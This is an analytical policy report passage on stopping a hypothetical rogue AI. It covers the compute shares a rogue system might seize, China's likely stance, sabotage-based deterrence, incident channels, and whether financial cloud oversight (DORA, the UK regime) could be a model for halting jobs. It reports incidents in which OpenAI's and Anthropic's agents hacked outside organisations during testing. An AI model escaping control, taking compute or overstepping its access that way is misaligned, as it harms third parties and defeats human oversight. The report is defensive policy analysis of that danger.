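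Cottier and Bye put Colossus 2 at about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI's late November figure of 1.48 million H100e for Colossus 2 would raise the ratio to about 18. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will have only 141,000 H100e by early 2028. Even so, it already has four times the 20,000 H100e that a rogue AI headquarters would need in Karnofsky's scenario.

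China's own factories are unlikely to raise its share of compute quickly. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the chip. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

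An American export decision could raise China's share much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so if the world total reaches about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, three million H200s would be about 6% of it, enough to raise China's share to about 11%.

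### Ally, neutral or lost?

Suppose a rogue AI has taken 1% of the world's compute, all of it outside China. China has 5%, and the other defenders control the remaining 94%.

| How defenders count China | Defenders' share | Rogue AI's share | Defenders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | 99% | 1% | 99 to 1 |
| Neutral | 94% | 1% | 94 to 1 |
| Available to the rogue AI | 94% | 6% | about 16 to 1 |

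Defenders have at least 94% of the compute in every case. The real legitimate share would be lower, but China's choice would still move the total by only five percentage points.

To find the point at which China's choice would matter, let *C* be China's share and *R* the share that the rogue AI has taken elsewhere. If the rogue AI gets all of China's compute as well, defenders keep their majority only while

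*C* + *R* < 50%

Defenders may want a bigger margin, since shares of peak speed are only a rough guide to how many AI workers each side can run. To keep at least twice as much compute as the rogue AI, they need *C* + *R* to stay below about 33%.

| Rogue AI's share outside China | Chinese share that would end the defenders' majority | Chinese share that would end their two-to-one lead |
|---|---|---|
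| 1% | 49% | 32% |
| 15%, about the most OpenAI may have used | 35% | 18% |
| 25%, about what Google owned | 25% | 8% |

With China at 5% of compute, defenders could lose all of Google's fleet and China's compute and still lead 70% to 30%. If H200 exports had raised China's share to 11%, their lead would be 64% to 36%, less than two to one. Which side China is on therefore matters to the majority argument mainly if defenders have already lost one of the largest fleets.

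If the goal is to deny a rogue AI compute, a neutral China could be almost as bad as a hostile one. A government that doesn't look for the AI gives it somewhere to run, even if it never intends to help. Even if every American provider refused it compute, that wouldn't remove copies already running in China.

### Would a rival government help?

The best reason to expect rival states to help defenders is that no government gains from an AI that nobody controls. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that loses control of its AI endangers all states.

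Besides chips, China could offer expertise. If a Chinese open-weight model went rogue, its developer would probably know best how to recognise it. These models already run well beyond China. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, Chinese models process about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

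But a government might doubt the evidence. Huxiu relays a CNN report that American military analysts used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was taking nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst spotted the error. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the incident. After a mistake like that, Beijing could reasonably ask for strong proof before switching off its own machines.

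Beijing might also suspect a pretext. If China has 5% of world compute and everyone else has 95%, the others lead by 19 to 1. If China alone switched off half its chips, that lead would grow to 38 to 1. If everyone switched off half, it would stay at 19 to 1, so China should find a proportional pause easier to accept.

Each side would still need to check that the other had complied. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a project followed the rules. But during a rogue AI emergency, both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI.

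A government might even hope to use the rogue system. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a close race could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Officials who found copies of a very capable foreign model on their own country's machines might want to study it before deleting it, and American officials would be as tempted as Chinese ones.

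Self-interest should lead China to help once the danger is obvious to everyone. But its reasons to hesitate are strongest in the first days, when cutting off a small deployment would do the most good. Defenders would therefore be wise to plan for China to stay neutral and treat early help as a bonus.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states can restrain one another without trust. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. If a state rushed to build an AI that could dominate its rivals or escape control, the rivals would sabotage the project, and that threat would discourage the state from trying.

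Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly serious measures, starting with spying on developers and moving on to covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants come next, followed by physical strikes and then wider hostilities. They doubt that a state could protect its machines by burying them, since underground construction can take three to five times as long and still leaves the machines open to hackers and insiders.

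They also recommend that states keep sabotage from turning into war by telling one another where the steps on the escalation ladder are, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. States could also build joint off-switches, which would be especially useful against a rogue AI because another government could act if the state where the AI was running hesitated.

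Concentration makes this kind of deterrence easier, since rivals can find a few huge sites and prepare to disable them. If an American developer lost control of a model at one of those sites, Chinese hackers might be able to stop it. But doing so would mean attacking the United States, and the attack would do little against copies scattered over many small machines.

Critics have challenged the comparison with nuclear weapons. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM calls for preventive attacks on projects still under way. A state that feared falling behind would have a reason to strike early. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments may be unable to tell how close a rival is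 to superintelligence, so they could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imagined one.

A rogue AI would make both problems worse. If chips in an American data centre started failing for no clear reason, engineers might not know whether China or an AI had caused it. Each government would also want secret access to the other's data centres so it could sabotage them at short notice, and a rogue AI that found this access could use it too. MAIM may discourage some reckless projects, but once a rogue AI exists, it is a poor reason to count a rival's compute on the defenders' side.

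### A warning channel without a staff

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI incidents. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that the two countries agreed at a May 2026 summit in Beijing to start a new round of AI safety talks. Former US officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, which is a practical reason to talk even if neither side trusts the other.

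In September, US and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite the countries' rivalry and American accusations of AI theft.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements after a summit in Washington. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by the end of November, and said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The American statement calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

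These were statements of intent. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported as the summit ended that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Huxiu considers the channel still a concept and notes that the two sides have not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. China wants equal treatment, so it is unlikely to accept a reporting threshold that Washington sets alone.

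EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that the talks had not yet happened. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, there was still no clear public report that the talks had taken place.

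Even a well-staffed channel could carry a warning only after a company had noticed the problem and told its government. It could still save days of argument about whether the other government was behind an attack, especially if officials had already agreed on what evidence to send. Companies would then have to cut the AI off.

### American chips on foreign soil

Chips that an American company owns in another country are hard to assign to any of the three tallies. In the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset, about 10% of computing performance was outside both the United States and China, and the planned campuses in the Gulf would add more. Three parties may claim the power to stop a job on such chips.

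| Who claims the power | What it could do within hours | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips' owner | stop jobs through the control plane | a failed control plane, or a local order to keep the machines running |
| The host state | send police or cut the power | not knowing which machines to stop, or wanting to use them |
| The exporting state | press an owner based in its own country | having no staff or legal authority at the site |

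The United States claims continuing authority over many exported chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule can apply when someone abroad changes how the chips are used, even if that person had no part in the original export. The government also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but generally exempts qualifying operators headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction.

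Export law is better at influencing future chip shipments than at stopping machines already in use. In May, the US export control bureau said that data-centre operators acting in good faith could keep using the chips they already had if they followed the other export rules (BIS, 2026). The threat of losing future chips might persuade an owner to cooperate, but an owner with a rogue AI on its machines would need to act long before its next delivery.

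A host state can quickly override the foreign owner of a technology company, but it may then spend weeks in a dispute with the owner's government. In a case that didn't involve AI compute, the Dutch government used an emergency law in September 2025 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Within days China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which left carmakers worried about running out of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks.

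Overlapping claims help if any one party can stop the job alone. Suppose the owner, the host state and the exporting state each have a 90% chance of being willing and able to act, independently of the others. The chance of stopping the job is then 99.9% if any of them can do it alone, but only 73% if all three have to agree. The owner and the host state could therefore agree in advance that either may order a short emergency stop, and settle compensation later.

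Chinese-owned chips in a third country are an even harder case. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia obtained advanced Nvidia chips through their subsidiaries without the required licences. Beijing would have the most influence over the owner of such chips, but the owner would have a reason to hide them because Washington would regard them as illegally obtained. If a rogue AI were running on such chips in Malaysia, the quickest way to stop it might be for Malaysian officials to cut the power, but they would need to know where the chips were.

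## Is financial regulators' oversight of cloud providers a model for compute?

Financial regulators' oversight of cloud providers is a good model for finding weaknesses in large compute fleets, but a poor one for stopping a rogue AI. EU and UK regulators can now examine the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which own about 60% of the world's AI compute. But they look mainly at services that financial firms use, which leaves out most of the machines on which a rogue AI is likely to start.

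### Suppliers that bank supervisors couldn't reach

Supervisors have long been able to inspect a bank's own computers. When banks moved their systems to the cloud, they began using computers owned by companies over which most supervisors had little direct authority. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud providers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly.

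Banks could not easily oversee cloud providers themselves. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), financial firms often had trouble negotiating contracts that met their regulators' requirements, or using audit rights already in their contracts. Providers sell much the same service to everyone, and few banks are big enough to make them change it. A bank also can't see how many other banks depend on the same provider.

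EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. Almost a third began with failures at suppliers or other outside organisations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Two thirds of all the incidents caused clients little or no disruption. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major incidents at euro area banks. Financial regulators therefore have much more experience with accidents than with deliberate attacks.

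### How the EU oversees a critical provider

The regulation, usually called the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. Most of it covers how financial firms manage their own technology. One part lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly.

To decide whether a supplier is critical, the authorities consider how much damage a large failure there would do, given the number of financial firms it serves and their total assets. They also consider how many of those firms are systemically important, how hard the supplier would be to replace, and whether the firms use it for essential functions, directly or through a subcontractor. A supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities designate it.

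Each critical supplier's lead overseer is whichever of the three authorities supervises the largest share of its financial customers by assets. The lead overseer can demand contracts, security audits and incident reports. It can also examine records, request data on network traffic, summon the supplier's representatives, and enter and seal buildings. It normally gives notice of an inspection, but need not in an emergency or when notice would defeat the purpose.

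After an investigation, the lead overseer issues recommendations. It might ask a supplier to install patches differently, or to change its services to prevent "single points of failure". The supplier has 60 days to accept or explain why it won't. The overseer can publicly name a supplier that gives a poor explanation, but it can't fine one for rejecting its recommendations.

It can fine a supplier only for obstruction, such as withholding information, resisting an inspection or failing to report what it has done about a recommendation. The penalty is up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of obstruction, for at most six months. The maximum is therefore

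182 × 1% = 1.82 days' turnover

or about 0.5% of a year's turnover. A supplier with $100 billion in annual revenue would pay at most about $500 million.

The strongest pressure on a supplier comes through its customers, because national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of a service. The lead overseer has three months after an inspection to issue its recommendations, and the supplier then has 60 days to answer. After warning a bank that it may issue an order, a national supervisor may take up to 60 more days to decide. If everyone uses the full time, the order comes about seven months after the inspection, and the bank then gets time to move its systems.

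The European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 technology suppliers to the finance industry as critical on November 18, 2025. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that they include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Meta, SpaceX and CoreWeave are not on the list, although they own some of the world's largest accelerator fleets.

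The European Banking Authority (EBA) is lead overseer for all 19 providers, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). By the end of 2025, the authorities had set up their examination teams and drafted oversight plans for 2026. There is still little public evidence of what this work has changed. At a panel summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a speaker from a large cloud provider called the transition "more evolutionary than revolutionary" because the company had been preparing for years. In the autumn, the authorities again warned about external dependencies, which EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026) lists among the financial system's key vulnerabilities.

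### Britain's version has binding rules

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", which the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee jointly. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that they apply only to designated companies. They therefore did not bind any company for the first 18 months.

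The first four designations, of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on July 13, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme of further designations. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17. These five provide services such as payments and investment software, and none is a major holder of AI compute.

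A designated company has to follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for financial firms. According to Tech Monitor, it must also test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says the company has to keep the regulators and the affected firms informed during a major incident.

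The British regulators also have stronger powers than the EU's lead overseer. They can direct a provider to do something or stop doing it, and can bar a provider that breaks the rules from serving financial firms.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | the three EU financial authorities | the Treasury |
| Designated so far | 19 companies | 9 companies |
| Who oversees | the European Banking Authority, for all 19 | the Bank of England, PRA and FCA |
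| What a provider must do | cooperate, and accept recommendations or explain why not | follow binding rules and directions |
| Main sanctions | fines for obstruction; orders to banks to leave | public censure; a ban on serving financial firms |
| What the oversight covers | mainly services behind financial firms' important functions | systemic services to financial firms |

### Which duties would make compute safer?

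Inspections could reduce the damage from a breach. Before the Storm-0558 intrusion, an inspector with access to the right records could have noticed that Microsoft had stopped replacing old signing keys, and a good test might have revealed that its email service accepted the wrong kind of key. Banks and AI developers often depend on the same identity systems, so fixing such flaws for banks would protect developers too, though it would do less for accelerator clusters with separate credentials.

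Outside inspectors could also help guard against misuse by insiders, particularly senior executives, because executives can't fire them. DORA's assessments cover governance, physical security and audits, so an inspector could ask how many administrators can redirect a fleet and whether anyone has to approve their changes. But the inspector would need regular copies of the logs to catch misuse as it happened, and DORA only provides for information requests and inspections.

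Oversight may be most useful against shared flaws. Each provider knows its own components, but a regulator that examines many providers can see where they all depend on the same component. It could then recommend that they install patches at different times, or that some switch to other software. But oversight could also create shared flaws. Under DORA, the authorities are supposed to develop common benchmarks and encourage best practices, and if every provider adopts the same recommended design, a flaw in it would expose all of them.

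Reporting duties would supply information that hardly exists for compute, on who uses it and how often it is used without authorisation. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. A compulsory register for compute would be much more reliable than current estimates of who uses the world's accelerators, which depend on leaked memos, revenue figures and satellite images. If large holders also had to report every unauthorised use of their machines, regulators could begin to replace the invented probabilities in the earlier model with ones based on reported incidents.

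Other duties mainly keep services running for customers. They include plans for leaving a provider, transition periods when the provider must keep serving a departing bank, and tools for moving data elsewhere. These would help defenders move essential work off a compromised cloud, but they wouldn't prevent the compromise.

A strong emphasis on continuity could even discourage providers from halting suspicious jobs. Financial regulators treat a stopped payment system as a failure, so providers have good reason to let requests through when a security check breaks, as Google promised to do after its 2025 outage. A regulator of compute would have to protect providers that halted suspicious jobs in good faith, as well as penalise those that let services fail.

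### Machines that no bank uses

Suppose a compute regulator designated every company that owned or used at least 2% of the world's AI compute. Based on figures for the end of 2025, the list would include seven owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX) and two developers that mostly rent (OpenAI and Anthropic). Nine companies is a manageable number, since the UK Treasury has already designated that many. But only four of the nine are on the British or EU lists.

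Even those four have large fleets that financial regulators don't examine. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* stresses that oversight covers only systemic services to finance, "not firms' wider operations". Those wider operations include the chips on which Google DeepMind trains its models, yet a dangerous rogue AI is most likely to arise in a developer's internal research.

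DORA also exempts technology companies that mainly serve their own financial group, although its drafters wrote that in-house services are not automatically less risky. The exemption makes some sense for banks, because regulators already supervise the whole group. But no comparable regulator supervises Meta's data centres, and a similar exemption for in-house computing in a compute law would exclude most of Meta's capacity and much of Google's.

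Stopping a job is an even bigger problem. The EU's lead overseer can't order a cloud provider to stop anything, and ordering banks to leave the provider would be useless against a rogue AI, since it would free up machines while the dangerous job kept running. The process is also too slow. An EU order to banks could take seven months, while the rogue deployment in the earlier example, doubling every three days, would pass the world total in about six weeks.

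Britain's power of direction is closer to what defenders need, but it exists to protect financial services. A compute regulator would need the power to order a provider to isolate a job within hours. Because an official could misuse that power to hurt a company or help its competitor, the order could expire after a day or two unless a court or an independent panel extended it, with compensation if the alarm proved false.

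The EU also has limited authority over machines outside its borders. DORA requires a critical supplier from outside the EU to have a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation, but the supplier's data centres can be anywhere. To inspect one outside the EU, the lead overseer needs the supplier's consent, and the host government must not object. Inspectors can then enter the building but can't seal it. Risk managers have questioned the regime's reach in the United States (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

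Most AI compute is in the United States, so an American regulator could oversee far more of it than a European one. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 already gives American bank regulators a narrower power to examine companies that perform services for banks. It has the same gap as the European laws, because it covers a data centre only through the work done there for banks.

DORA states in its preamble that its oversight framework should not become a model for EU supervision, even in other areas of finance. It also explains that the framework covers cloud providers in the absence of a general EU authority for digital oversight. A compute regulator would be closer to that missing authority than to a bank supervisor.

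### Could the AI Act fill the gap?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models rather than the machines that run them. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models, restricting their sale in the EU and fining developers up to 3% of yearly turnover. The maximum fine is about six times DORA's and, unlike DORA's, can be imposed for failing to reduce risks.

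The first serious test of these powers concerns incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission is looking into both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office's requests to leading developers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

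By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wants to know whether the agents breached any organisations based in the EU.

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, since they happened during tests. But the people Bloomberg spoke to said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

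The lawyers' argument seems strongest for the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the company never intended to release that model. It is weaker for a model already on sale, and a developer might also have to explain what its tests revealed about the risks of related models that customers use. If the lawyers win, the AI Act will apply only after the stage when the most capable models first become dangerous. If the Commission wins, it will be able to ask how developers contain agents on their research clusters, a question financial regulators can't ask.

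Neither outcome would give the AI Office control of a data centre. The Office could restrict the sale of a model, but that wouldn't remove copies the developer runs internally, and it couldn't order SpaceX or Amazon to disconnect them. An unreleased model that escaped on a developer's own cluster might fall outside both laws, because it would have no customers and the cluster wouldn't be serving any banks.

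### What the companies say

A common worry is that every country will create its own regime. Providers could then spend a lot of time answering the same questions for different regulators, or receive conflicting recommendations. When the Treasury designated Bloomberg, Bloomberg's European director said that "a coherent global approach will be key", according to Wraight. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026) reports that the British and EU authorities signed an agreement in January to coordinate their oversight. Conflicts over compute would be harder to settle if one government ordered a halt and another wanted the machines to keep running.

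Providers can also object that a change meant to protect banks may harm their other cloud customers. DORA gives them 30 days to explain such effects before the overseer issues a recommendation. That is a sensible safeguard for a new patching policy, but an emergency order would have to be issued before the provider gave its explanation.

A more serious objection is that the regulator could itself become a single point of failure. An office that kept detailed notes on the weaknesses of nine large fleets would be an attractive target for a hostile state or a rogue AI. Secrecy rules like DORA's don't keep out hackers. The regulator could reduce the danger by having inspectors read sensitive documents at the provider's site and take away only their conclusions, although this would make it harder to compare providers and find shared flaws.

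Paying for oversight of compute should be easier than staffing it. DORA's overseers charge critical suppliers the full cost of the work, in proportion to turnover. Under a similar rule, nine of the world's richest technology companies could easily fund a specialist team. The staff would need to understand both accelerator clusters and misaligned models, and many of the people who do work for the companies under inspection.

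So far the large providers have mostly welcomed oversight in public. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle all expressed support in the British government's announcement, and Google said the framework could improve resilience "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". But statements in a government press release are weak evidence of what companies think privately, and the present rules mainly require reliability, which customers already want. Providers would probably be much less welcoming to a regulator with the power to halt the work of a tenant that pays $3 billion a month.
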